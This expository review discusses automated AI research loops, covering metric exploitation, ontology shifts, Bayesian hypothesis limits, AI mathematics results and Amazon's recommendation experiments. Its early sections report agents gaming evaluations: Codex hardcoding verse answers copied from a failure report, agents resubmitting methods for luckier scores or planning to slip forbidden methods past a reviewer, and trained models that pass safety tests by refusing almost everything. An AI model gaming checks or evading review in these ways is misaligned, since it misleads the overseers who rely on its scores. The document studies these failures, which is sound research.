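How far a bad metric misleads a loop also depends on the agent. In July 2026, *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* reported an experiment in which two agents ran the same loop on a real app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran correctly. The program had to use an error-prone speech-recognition transcript to identify which verses a person had recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that were not recitation. The score added the error rates for these three tasks, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

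Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. Neither could edit the evaluator, but the first study had no hidden data, and its failure report printed the right answer whenever the program made a mistake.

All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude Code then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, declined to write special cases for single recordings, and labelled the remaining failures "structurally unwinnable". Codex continued and wrote answers into the program, including a rule that matched a single garbled transcript and returned the verse it belonged to. Two Codex runs scored better than the answer key, which scored about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels.

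For the second study, the researchers hid 107 of the 258 recordings and told both agents they had done so. They also removed the right answers from the failure report and isolated the runs from one another.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First study: score on visible data | 0.062 to 0.088 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| First study: verse numbers written into the program | 0 in every run | 19 to 41 per run |
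| Second study: score on visible data | 0.044 to 0.098 | 0.008 to 0.045 |
| Second study: mean score on hidden data | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study: the same, without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex stopped hardcoding verse numbers altogether. Its poor mean on the hidden data comes from one run that mistook a single recording for recitation. Only two hidden recordings were not recitation, so that one mistake lowered the score by 0.5. On the other two jobs, Codex did better than Claude Code and varied less between runs, although the researchers had expected its work to generalize poorly. The first study has no scores on hidden data, so nobody knows how well the programs with hardcoded answers would have handled new recordings.

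Under identical instructions, three runs cheated and three did not, so a visible, flawed metric doesn't by itself make an agent cheat. The results also don't establish that GPT-5.5 is generally more prone to cheating than Opus 4.8, since the agents differed in their software as well as their models, each had three runs on one task, and Codex stopped hardcoding once the setup changed. The researchers made all the changes at once, so it's unclear which one stopped the hardcoding. Removing the answers from the failure report is a strong candidate, because it left Codex much less to copy.

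### Failing to notice a bad metric, and exploiting one

The lookup-table compiler and the hardcoded verses are exploits, where the agent uses a weakness in the test. More often, an agent just doesn't notice that its metric is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues found many failures of this kind and few deliberate exploits. In one of the database programs they examined, each type of query worked alone, but the parts could not pass information to one another. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to deceive anyone, since it had built what the visible tests checked.

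A score can't show whether an agent knew it was exploiting the metric, so evidence of that has to come from the agent's reasoning or actions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of smaller models. With the help of an AI monitor, they read the reasoning behind 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", so it knew the method had not improved. Other agents planned how to get a forbidden method past the reviewer.

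The two problems call for different responses. An explicit ban can discourage an agent from exploiting the metric, but it doesn't help when the agent mistakenly believes its database works. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agents rarely cheated when the instructions prohibited it.

An agent that notices a fault can also report it. In the Quran experiment, Claude Code and Codex each flagged one recording as probably mislabelled and declined to fit it, and a person later confirmed the error. The error was in the data, however, and neither agent proposed a different metric. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a loop that stopped relying on its internal metric after record scores on it failed to improve an external result.

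### What the remedies leave unsolved

Using several metrics makes it harder for a method to succeed by improving only one of them. For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and none on another, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on an unseen test. When the researchers let the agents optimise only one test of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two unseen tests of the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

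A single test also rewarded crude solutions. In a similar trial on harmful requests, many methods scored well by teaching the model to refuse almost everything, and only a separate check on harmless requests, which someone had to think of beforehand, caught them. Even with several tests, the researchers could learn little from which methods ranked highest. A separate audit measured deception in simulated conversations, with lower scores being better. The untrained model scored 7.5, the winning method 5.7, and a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4. *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, by Amazon's recommendation team, likewise found that reporting extra metrics reduced but did not eliminate the agent's fixation on one number.

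Hidden tests catch both exploits and honest failures, but a loop that consults them repeatedly starts to select for solutions that pass them too. He and colleagues therefore used three sets of data. The loop optimised its score on the first, a separate program checked the second every ten rounds, and nobody looked at the third until the end. The table gives the average over their four tasks.

| Addition to the plain loop | Gain on the loop's own metric (plain loop = 1) | Share of that gain on the untouched data |
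|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Return the version that did best on the hidden test | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Go back when the hidden test lags too far behind | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Push the agent towards more varied ideas, with no hidden test | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Go back when needed, and push for variety | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Checking the hidden test every ten rounds does not seem to have caused overfitting to it, because all the methods, including those that never used the second set, lost about the same small amount between the second and third sets. Variety alone helped more than the hidden test alone, which suggests that the problem comes partly from what the agent proposes and not only from how the loop selects. Even with the best method, a quarter of the visible gain did not carry over.

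Making hidden tests visible does not always solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 percentage points to 9. For the C compiler, it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once.

An audit of a candidate's separate effects examines where it helps, where it harms and why. In the fire experiment, a second program did this audit after the agent had finished, rejected the formula with the highest score and accepted the gentler one. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that this decision must be made outside the agent, because the agent is optimising the score in question. Their evidence is suggestive, since the original prompt already required regional checks and an agent working from it alone still made results worse in the boreal regions. But the outside judge was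 also GPT-5.5, so it may miss the same problems as the agent. An audit also cannot supply missing causes. The permitted inputs left out lightning, wind and fires that people start, and perhaps no formula built on them could get every region right.

Audits can keep a loop working toward its intended goal when its score is easy to game. Li and colleagues had an agent design tests for AI research agents and counted lower scores on those tests as progress. The agent could easily lower the scores by setting impossible tasks. In the fifth round, it produced its hardest test so far, on which the test-takers scored 47.4, but an AI reviewer rejected the test as infeasible. The loop went back to an earlier version and, three rounds later, produced a test that passed every check and had a lower score of 43.5.

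Outside intervention during a search can also backfire. The Massachusetts General Hospital team added an agent to steer its symptom loop, but the agent overcorrected, and the loop swung between missing cases and raising false alarms. Picking the best iteration after the search ended worked better, provided that the selection measure counts missed cases.

Finally, auditors miss some cheating. Li and colleagues tested how well models find cheating in 169 transcripts of research runs, most of which contained cheating that the researchers had planted. Half the transcripts had 264 commands or more, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false accusations. Because all the transcripts contained cheating that someone had already identified, the test doesn't measure how well models find kinds of failure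 that nobody has identified yet.

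## Whether a search can go beyond the terms it started with

An agent without data on lightning can improve a fire formula only so far before it needs a term that its problem definition doesn't contain. Researchers have argued for more than fifty years about whether a program can find such terms for itself.

### Why few problems arrive well structured

Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what a problem needs if a program is to solve it by search. Simon was one of the founders of AI research. In his account, a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions:

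1. A machine can apply a definite test to any proposed solution.
2. A problem space (a way of describing possible situations) can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between.
3. It can also represent the moves from one situation to another.
4. It can represent anything the solver might learn about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the real world, its model predicts the effects of its actions accurately.
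6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computing.

Karpathy's autoresearch easily meets the first condition but not the fourth, because an agent that read about a better training text would not be allowed to use it.

Simon argued that hardly any real problem meets all six conditions. Even proving a theorem in formal logic, where a program can check the proof, can fail to meet them, because a mathematician may also reason about the formal language from outside or borrow the plan of a proof about something else. A theorem that would take far too much work to prove in the original terms may be easy to prove in others. Simon thought that what people call ingenuity generally means breaking the fourth condition.

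Chess has a different difficulty. The best move exists in principle, but no program can compute it in a practical amount of time, so programs maximise an approximate score instead. Playing a whole game is not a well-structured problem, even though choosing one move is, because the opponent's reply is often unexpected and leaves the program with a new position.

Simon concluded that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. He accepted that much of the effort goes into this preparation, but he did not accept that the search afterwards is trivial. If it were, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be difficult for people.

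### Solving a problem and finding one

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call the search the "easy problem" of science and the preparation the "hard problem". AlphaFold solved an easy problem in this sense, though doing so took a great deal of engineering. The input was a protein's amino acid sequence, the output was a three-dimensional structure, and the error was the distance between the predicted and true positions.

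The hard problem is deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it should satisfy. Scientists have to do this before they can search for a theory, and they usually do it more than once, because a theory may contradict itself or explain more than they expected. Battleday and Gershman think that graduate students regularly redefine problems on a small scale, so the hard problem isn't confined to scientific revolutions.

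Their clearest example is STAHLp, a program that "discovered" oxygen. It started with two beliefs from the 1770s. One held that mercury consists of mercury calx (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought metals lost when heated. The other held that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Putting the first belief into the second gives

$$\text{calx} = \text{calx} + \text{phlogiston} + \text{gas},$$

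which leaves phlogiston and the gas equal to nothing. STAHLp treated this as an error, listed ways to balance the equation, and chose the repair that disturbed the fewest other beliefs. That repair added the gas to the mercury side of the first belief, so that mercury takes up the gas when it turns into calx.

People had already solved much of the problem when they chose how to state it for STAHLp. The program could treat the gas as an ingredient like any other, but chemists in continental Europe didn't think air took part in chemical combinations. It rejected any equation with nothing on one side, although many chemists of the time believed substances could dissipate completely. It also received two convenient facts from a large and contradictory record, which included evidence that some metals did not gain weight when heated.

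Antoine Lavoisier had to make these choices himself. He included air in his account of chemical reactions, measured it before and after, and required the total weights to balance. In research-loop terms, he changed the ontology first and then the metric.

The example shows that a program can reproduce a discovery it could not have made, because the people who write the program already know which concepts will matter. It is weaker evidence about current agents, because STAHLp could use only the names and rules it was given, while a language model was trained on text about most of the concepts scientists have used.

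### General relativity and the missing error signal

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have a deeper limitation. Zahavy accepts that they are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but considers them "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new scientific premises. The rule that rain makes the street wet illustrates the difference. Deduction starts from the rule and the rain, and concludes that the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days and wet streets. Abduction starts from a surprising wet street and proposes a cause, which may require a new rule.

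His example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. The only known anomaly was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicted. Astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A program that minimised prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, and adding a planet would have been a much simpler fix than curved spacetime.

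Einstein started instead from a thought experiment. Someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and someone in a sealed box that accelerates through empty space sees dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects. Zahavy thinks this step depended on imagined physical experience, and suggests that AI systems will need simulated worlds to act in before they can make similar steps.

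The history shows that a theory can predict accurately and still be wrong about what exists, but it doesn't show that a language model would have been stuck with such a theory. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein had a signal other than prediction error, the conflict between Newton's instantaneous forces and the fields of electromagnetism. Zahavy considers it plausible that an AI system could find such a conflict in the scientific literature. A loop that scores only predictions would miss it because of the metric, not because of a limit in the model.

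Zahavy also thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if it started from Einstein's assumptions of 1915. In 1913, Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because he wrongly believed they failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed the theory by about two years. A program that dropped one assumption at a time and tried again might have caught the mistake sooner.

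The remaining claim is that a model trained on text can't invent a premise like Einstein's. Zahavy offers no experiment to support it. Einstein's route to one theory doesn't show that every route needs physical sensation, and people have written a great deal about what falling and accelerating feel like.

### A learner with the wrong hypotheses

The difficulty is easier to see in an example small enough to calculate. A learner considers two hypotheses about a coin: heads has a probability of either 0.5 or 0.8. It finds them equally likely at first. The coin then lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for 100 flips. The two hypotheses give this sequence the probabilities

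$$0.5^{100} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8^{50}\times 0.2^{50} = 0.4^{100},$$

so the evidence favours 0.5 by a factor of $1.25^{100}$, or about 5 billion. The learner is now almost certain that the coin is fair, and gives the next flip a 50% chance of heads. Anyone who looked at the sequence would expect heads.

The learner's arithmetic is correct. The order of the flips doesn't affect their probability under either hypothesis, so the ratio would be the same if all fifty heads had come first. More data would only strengthen the wrong conclusion, since each further pair of flips multiplies the ratio by about 1.56.

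The learner could also be given the hypothesis that the first flip is random and the coin alternates from then on. Under this hypothesis, the sequence has a probability of one half, about $6\times10^{29}$ times its probability under a fair coin. Even if the learner had initially given alternation one chance in a trillion, it would prefer alternation by the fortieth flip. But Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's existing probability, so no number of flips can raise that probability if it starts at zero.

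The learner can detect the problem only by checking whether either hypothesis fits the data at all, for example by counting the switches between heads and tails. Among 99 pairs of neighbouring flips, a fair coin should switch about 49.5 times, with a standard deviation of about 5. The sequence has 99 switches, which is about ten standard deviations too many. The 0.8 coin should switch only about 32 times, so it fits even worse.

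The check has to examine the right property. Counting heads would not reveal the alternation, because a fair coin also gives 50 heads in 100 flips on average. A more general check is to compress the record with a method chosen in advance. If the coin is fair and the method's coded messages need no end marker, the chance of saving $k$ or more bits is at most $2^{-k}$. A method that describes the 100 flips in 40 bits saves 60 bits, so the fair coin is no longer credible, even though nobody suspected alternation beforehand. This check still misses any pattern that the method can't express.

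A research loop also compares its candidates only with one another, so it can correctly choose the better of two fire formulas without showing that both leave out lightning.

In *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, Olivieri and Hernández (2026) propose an outside check for scientific theories. They fit a theory separately to a familiar range of conditions and to a new one, then test whether the two versions agree where the ranges overlap. They also check whether the theory respects known limits and constraints. If no adjustment within the theory's language removes the conflict, the language needs a new element.

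One of their examples is the addition of velocities. Suppose a vehicle moves at 60% of the speed of light and fires a probe forward at the same speed relative to itself. Simple addition gives the probe a speed of 120% of the speed of light, while special relativity gives about 88%. At a thousandth of these speeds, the two rules differ by less than one part in a million, so low-speed data would hardly distinguish them. In a small benchmark of such cases, the check usually ranked the intended change first. But the researchers had supplied a short list of possible changes, so the benchmark tests whether a program can recognise the right extension, not whether it could invent one.

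### Giving a new possibility some probability

A learner that has noticed the alternation must also decide how strongly to believe in it. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, offer a partial rule. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules out some possibilities, and those that remain share the freed probability in proportion. Karni and Vierø apply the same principle in reverse. When someone discovers new possibilities, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same:

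$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(s')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s')}.$$

If three possibilities have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a newly discovered fourth receives 20%, the first three fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the fourth should receive.

Their possibilities are states of the world, each of which specifies the consequence of every available action. Two actions, each with two possible consequences, give $2^2 = 4$ states. Discovering a third consequence adds five new states, for a total of $3^2 = 9$. Discovering a third action instead splits each of the four original states in two, which gives $2^3 = 8$. People can also discover that an action has a consequence they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without knowing that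 the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

The same rule makes sense for the coin's hypotheses, although they are not states in this sense. The learner should keep its ratio of 5 billion to one between the two original hypotheses and take probability from both for the new one, alternation. If it saved the flips, it can calculate how much to take by choosing a starting probability for alternation and applying Bayes' rule to the whole record. That starting probability is a judgment, and it should be low for a hypothesis devised after seeing the data, since such a hypothesis will always fit them. In this case, the evidence for alternation is strong enough to outweigh almost any starting probability, however low.

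A learner could also prepare for surprises. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet describe. The coin learner might reserve 1% for "something else", which would give it a reason to run outside checks. But "something else" doesn't assign a probability to any sequence of flips, so the flips can't raise or lower the 1% until someone specifies what the "something else" is.

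Reverse Bayesianism doesn't cover a change in what someone wants. Karni and Vierø assume that preferences among the old consequences stay the same, and a requirement change breaks this assumption. When the user in the earlier example asked for responses within 11 ms, version C went from best to unusable, although nobody had learned anything new about it.

### When the old goal has no single translation

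A new ontology can also make it unclear what the old goal was. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, illustrates this with an agent built to make as much diamond as possible. The goal looks precise because the amount of diamond can be defined as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose programmers who know about atoms, but not what atoms contain, build an agent to make diamonds, and the agent can only model the world as made of indivisible atoms. Experiments then reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and carry on making diamonds. The agent can't, because none of its hypotheses contains a proton. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum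 physics and sending the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer.

Considering more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Some of these explanations will predict its camera images very well, but they can be programs of any form, and no general rule identifies which part of a program, if any, represents diamond. An agent with a goal about diamond can therefore have an excellent model of the world and no way to apply its goal to that model.

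Even an agent that understands nuclei must choose whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 has six protons and bonds like ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, so it counts if carbon means any atom with six protons but not if six neutrons are also required. The choice affects ordinary diamonds too, because about 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has one extra neutron. If an atom counts as diamond only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, a natural diamond contains about 5% less "diamond", since $0.989^5 \approx 0.946$.

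The agent couldn't work out which definition the programmers meant by learning more physics, because they hadn't thought about neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since someone could know every detail of a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. The agent could ask the programmers, but only if it can find them in its new model of the world.

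A goal is easy to translate between ontologies when it depends only on something both contain, as autoresearch's score depends on bytes. A language model can describe carbon at many levels, so it is unlikely to invent a giant computer to save the concept of an indivisible atom. But someone, or some rule, would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

### How a search can acquire new terms

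Simon thought that programs could solve ill-structured problems without any new kind of mechanism, by turning them into a series of well-structured ones. His example is an architect who begins with little more than a client's needs and a budget. Thinking about a house leads the architect to consider a floor plan and a structure, the structure leads to utilities, and the utilities lead to heating. Heating introduces requirements that nobody mentioned at the start, such as keeping the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. The architect is working on a fairly definite problem at any moment, but information from memory, handbooks and drawings keeps changing it.

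Simon proposed that a program could do the same by alternating between two processes. One solves the current problem, and the other detects familiar features and retrieves goals, constraints and options connected with them. He also cited an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments contributed requirements for things such as guns, engines and signals, then met to settle the conflicts.

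A known weakness of this method is that a later step can undo an earlier solution, so the finished design may break a requirement it once met. A loop that works this way should test its final result against every requirement it has collected, not just the latest.

In 1973, Simon wrote that AI programs mostly lacked a very large memory of potentially relevant information. Language models now have one, and this is probably the best reply to Battleday and Gershman. A model that is improving a fire formula already has the concept of lightning available, but it has to retrieve it at the right time and get the data. Much human research also imports concepts that already exist elsewhere, as when Einstein turned to Grossmann for the mathematics of curved space.

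Memory helps less when nobody has had the necessary idea. Simon observed that a solver fits new information into the formats it already has, which tends to keep the problem defined as it was.

Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, argue that even the creation of concepts follows rules that a program could use. They write some of these rules in type theory, a formal language for stating what kind of thing a term refers to and how it may combine with others. One rule keeps a property fixed and another changes a concept, roughly as Einstein kept the speed of light constant and let time change. They had a program reconstruct this path to the relativity of time. This makes concept formation look less mysterious, but the objection to STAHLp applies here too, because Aguilar and Aguirre took their rules from a discovery whose outcome they already knew.

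An agent that can write arbitrary code also has almost no formal limit on what it can represent. It can add a variable for lightning or write a test for alternation. Unlike the coin learner, which gave alternation a probability of zero, such an agent has some chance, however small, of proposing almost any idea, so the remaining question is how long that takes.

Suppose one proposal in a million contains the necessary idea. At five minutes per experiment, the agent would need about nine and a half years on average with one GPU, or three and a half days with a thousand. If a better model or better instructions raised the odds to one in a thousand, one GPU would take three and a half days. An idea with several parts takes much longer to find if the parts help only in combination. If an agent includes each of three parts independently with a probability of 1%, all three appear together once in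 a million proposals. The acceptance rule rejects versions with only one or two of the parts, so they are lost unless an archive keeps them.

These estimates hold only if the evaluation metric gives the idea a good score when the search proposes it. If the metric gives the idea no credit, generating more proposals will not help the search identify it.

### What AI mathematics shows

Recent work in mathematics is strong evidence of how far a search can get starting from a fixed question. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear from about mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the formal version is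 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The invariant subspace problem followed on 2 December. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space keeps at least one line in place. The transformation may stretch or rotate the points on that line, but they stay on it. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar holds in infinite dimensions. They asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with notions of length and angle) maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space.

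An internal Claude model proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is the Hilbert-space problem, not the version for the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

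This result is evidence that a search can go beyond the terms of its question. The question is about operators and subspaces, but it doesn't describe the operator that settles it. A proof checker can't confirm that a construction works until a person or program has proposed it. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) had already concluded in August that recent results refute the strongest claims that AI merely recombines what it has read.

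But people had posed both questions. The Riemann hypothesis was on the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2000 list of Millennium Prize Problems, and the standard for a correct answer never changed during the work. Jedlička likewise finds that current systems depend on scientists to formulate problems and evaluate the results.

It can also be hard to tell how much of a method is new. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid motion. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that the company later acknowledged Spanish researchers' contribution, and quotes the claim "the method is ours". People interviewed for El Comercio's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* (2026) saw no creative leap in the result.

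These results don't refute Zahavy's thesis, partly because he limited his proposal to the physical sciences and had already acknowledged that models were advancing quickly in formal proof. They do make it less plausible that models can't produce new ideas at all. They have less bearing on whether a model would notice that researchers in a field are asking the wrong question, since none of these problems required it to.

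### Which version of the claim survives

A search isn't always confined to the terms it started with, because an agent that writes code and was trained on a wide range of text can use concepts that are not in its problem definition. The evaluator is a more plausible limit. A loop can adopt a new concept when it improves the existing score, but that score can't be used to judge the value of anything it doesn't measure.

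In the fire example, permission to use lightning data might be enough, because better predictions would raise the loop's existing score. If the people using the model instead decide that smoke matters more than burned area, lightning data may still help, but the old score can't show how much, or how to weigh a smoky fire in an empty region against a smaller one near a city.

To change the score sensibly, an agent needs information from outside the score, such as a failed check, a contradiction in the literature or a request from a user. It may also have to decide what the old goal means in the new terms, as with carbon-14. None of this proves that an AI agent could never do these things. How often current agents do them without being asked is an empirical question.

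## How loops get out of an exhausted line of search

A research loop can stall even with a sound metric and plenty of budget left. It keeps adjusting the same idea for smaller and smaller gains, and the acceptance rule doesn't indicate where else to look. Amazon's book recommendation team ran into this repeatedly during twelve weeks of automated research. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (September 2026), the team concludes that its agents worked well within one approach but needed outside direction to move to another.

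### Two systems with different metrics

The team ran more than 220 experiments on two systems developed by separate groups. System A turns each book into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, so that books customers tend to buy together are close together. For a book that a customer bought, the evaluator finds the six books with the nearest embeddings. The system's metric, Recall@6, is the percentage of cases in which those six include the customer's next purchase. The team chose six because a customer sees about that many recommendations at once.

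System B sorts books into a hierarchy by giving each one a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code form a broad cluster, books that also share the second code form a smaller cluster inside it, and so on. Its main metric, weighted coherence, measures how alike the books in a cluster are:

$$\text{weighted coherence} = 0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3,$$

where $L_k$ is the average similarity between the embeddings of books in the same cluster at level $k$. The broadest level counts most because customers encounter it most often. Assigning books to clusters at random scores 0.26, and the team's hand-tuned version scored 0.348.

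An experiment on System A took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs and cost about 760 times as much as one on System B, which took 6 to 52 minutes on a single GPU. System A's agent could also rewrite the whole training script, while System B's agent could change only the settings and the architecture of the network that computes the codes.

### System A and the Criticizer

Three agents eventually shared the work on System A. The Researcher (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote a complete training script for each experiment, and the Code Fixer (Claude Opus 4.6) repaired the script before it ran. In its first use, the Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs, including one that would have run an eight-GPU job on a single GPU for more than ten hours. The Criticizer (also Opus 4.6) was used only when progress had stalled. It read the history of the search and wrote two to five sentences of advice.

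The loop calls the Criticizer when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five iterations. If $s_i$ is the best Recall@6 after iteration $i$, the condition is

$$\frac{s_i - s_{i-5}}{s_{i-5}} < 0.08.$$

So a search that was at 5.00% five iterations ago must have reached 5.40% to continue undisturbed. The team found by trial that a window of three iterations reacted to noise, while a window of eight wasted too much computing. Five iterations of System A already take two to four days. The rule can't distinguish a poor approach from a problem with little left to gain, since both produce small improvements.

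| Configuration of System A | Best Recall@6 | Relative to hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers tuning by hand for four weeks | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| One agent, changing only settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| One agent, changing any code | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82 |

When Recall@6 was at 5.48%, the Researcher had spent five iterations looking for better ways to combine features that earlier steps had compressed to 128 numbers. The Criticizer then wrote, "The gap is not a modeling problem—it is an input representation problem." It told the Researcher to describe each book by the books that customers bought with it. The Researcher did this and added the books that customers bought with those. Recall@6 rose to 5.98% in three iterations. Later experiments built on the new representation and reached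 6.90%.

### System B and metric fixation

System B had no Criticizer, so people changed its direction between runs. Before the first change, the agent had raised weighted coherence from 0.348 to 0.691 by finding a better architecture, larger batches and a larger set of codes. The team then moved to a larger dataset and added a measure of genre purity, and coherence barely changed, at 0.692. Next, the team switched to embeddings that reflected only the books' content, and coherence fell to 0.633. Finally, the team combined content with data on customers' behaviour and coherence reached 0.735, the best result of the campaign.

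By these figures, almost nine-tenths of the total gain came before anyone redirected the search, and one of the human changes of direction made the results worse. But the figures may not be fully comparable, because weighted coherence depends on the similarity between embeddings. If the team calculated it from whichever embeddings were in use at the time, each switch of embeddings also changed the measure.

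The larger set of codes let the agent raise the score without improving the hierarchy. Splitting a cluster of cookbooks by cuisine raises coherence because each part is more uniform. If the splitting continues, many clusters end up with a single book, and customers can't use them to browse. The agent kept splitting clusters until the team limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the clusters were.

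The team calls this metric fixation because the agent never questioned its metric or whether its targets were achievable. This was a proxy error, and the agent had information about what the proxy missed, because the team reported several other measures and explained in the instructions why each mattered.

System B had to meet three usability criteria: weighted coherence, genre purity and median cluster size. None of its 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments, met all three. The team decided that the criteria were in conflict and that more tuning wouldn't help. One of the researchers instead designed a processing step outside the model. The failed runs were a good reason to try something else, though they didn't prove that no solution existed.

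The agent could not have made the same decision, because it wasn't allowed to change the evaluation or add a step outside the model. The team acknowledges that this restriction was deliberate. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the agent didn't think to question its metric, but none about how well it would have replaced the metric if allowed to.

### A discovery outside the metric

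An agent can follow even a single score too closely, although the team considers System A immune to metric fixation because it had only one. That score, Recall@6, did not reflect an important gap in coverage. Customers' purchase records covered only about 17% of the items in the catalogue. The other 83% had no embedding, so the system could never recommend them. The engineers who tuned the system by hand had omitted these items.

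During an experiment on an unrelated loss function, the Researcher noticed the gap. It proposed a small network that would estimate a book's embedding from its text and place it in the same space as the others. After the Code Fixer corrected one bug, coverage rose 5.8-fold in a single iteration. Nobody had asked for this change, and the agent's instructions did not mention coverage.

Recall@6 doesn't measure coverage. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes a tradeoff between recall@6 and coverage, probably because wider coverage means more candidate books for the same six places. The agent had changed part of the problem's ontology, the set of books the system dealt with, for a reason that its metric didn't capture. This is direct evidence against the claim that current agents never make such changes unprompted.

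It is also a single case from more than 60 experiments. The agent could see the gap only because the team had given it statistics about the data, and the team thinks it would otherwise have worked on the same 17% indefinitely. The agent also did not propose a new metric that would reward coverage.

### Whether redirection has to come from outside

The Amazon team concludes that "paradigm shifts require external redirection". The timing in System A supports this, since the search stalled, the Criticizer gave a new direction and the score then rose sharply. But the configurations in the table ran in sequence in a single campaign, and later runs inherited the findings of earlier ones. The team did not continue the search from 5.48% without the Criticizer, and it acknowledges that extra iterations may explain part of the gain.

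The advice convincingly explains the 0.50 percentage points gained in the next three iterations. It explains the other 0.92 points less well, because they also depended on the Researcher's later ideas, such as a new way to combine information from neighbouring books. The final figure is also a peak, and the same model averaged 6.18% when the team tested it on 11 dates of customer purchases. If 5.48% was a typical score for the earlier version, the whole gain after the directive was about 0.70 points instead of 1.42.

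The best score rose by 1.31 points after the Code Fixer joined, even though it gave no strategic advice. The approach may have looked exhausted partly because some good ideas were in scripts that didn't run properly.

The Criticizer was a model, so its success doesn't show that a person has to intervene. "External" means outside the Researcher's line of search. The Criticizer also ran on a more capable model than the Researcher, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a fresh view and how much from a better model.

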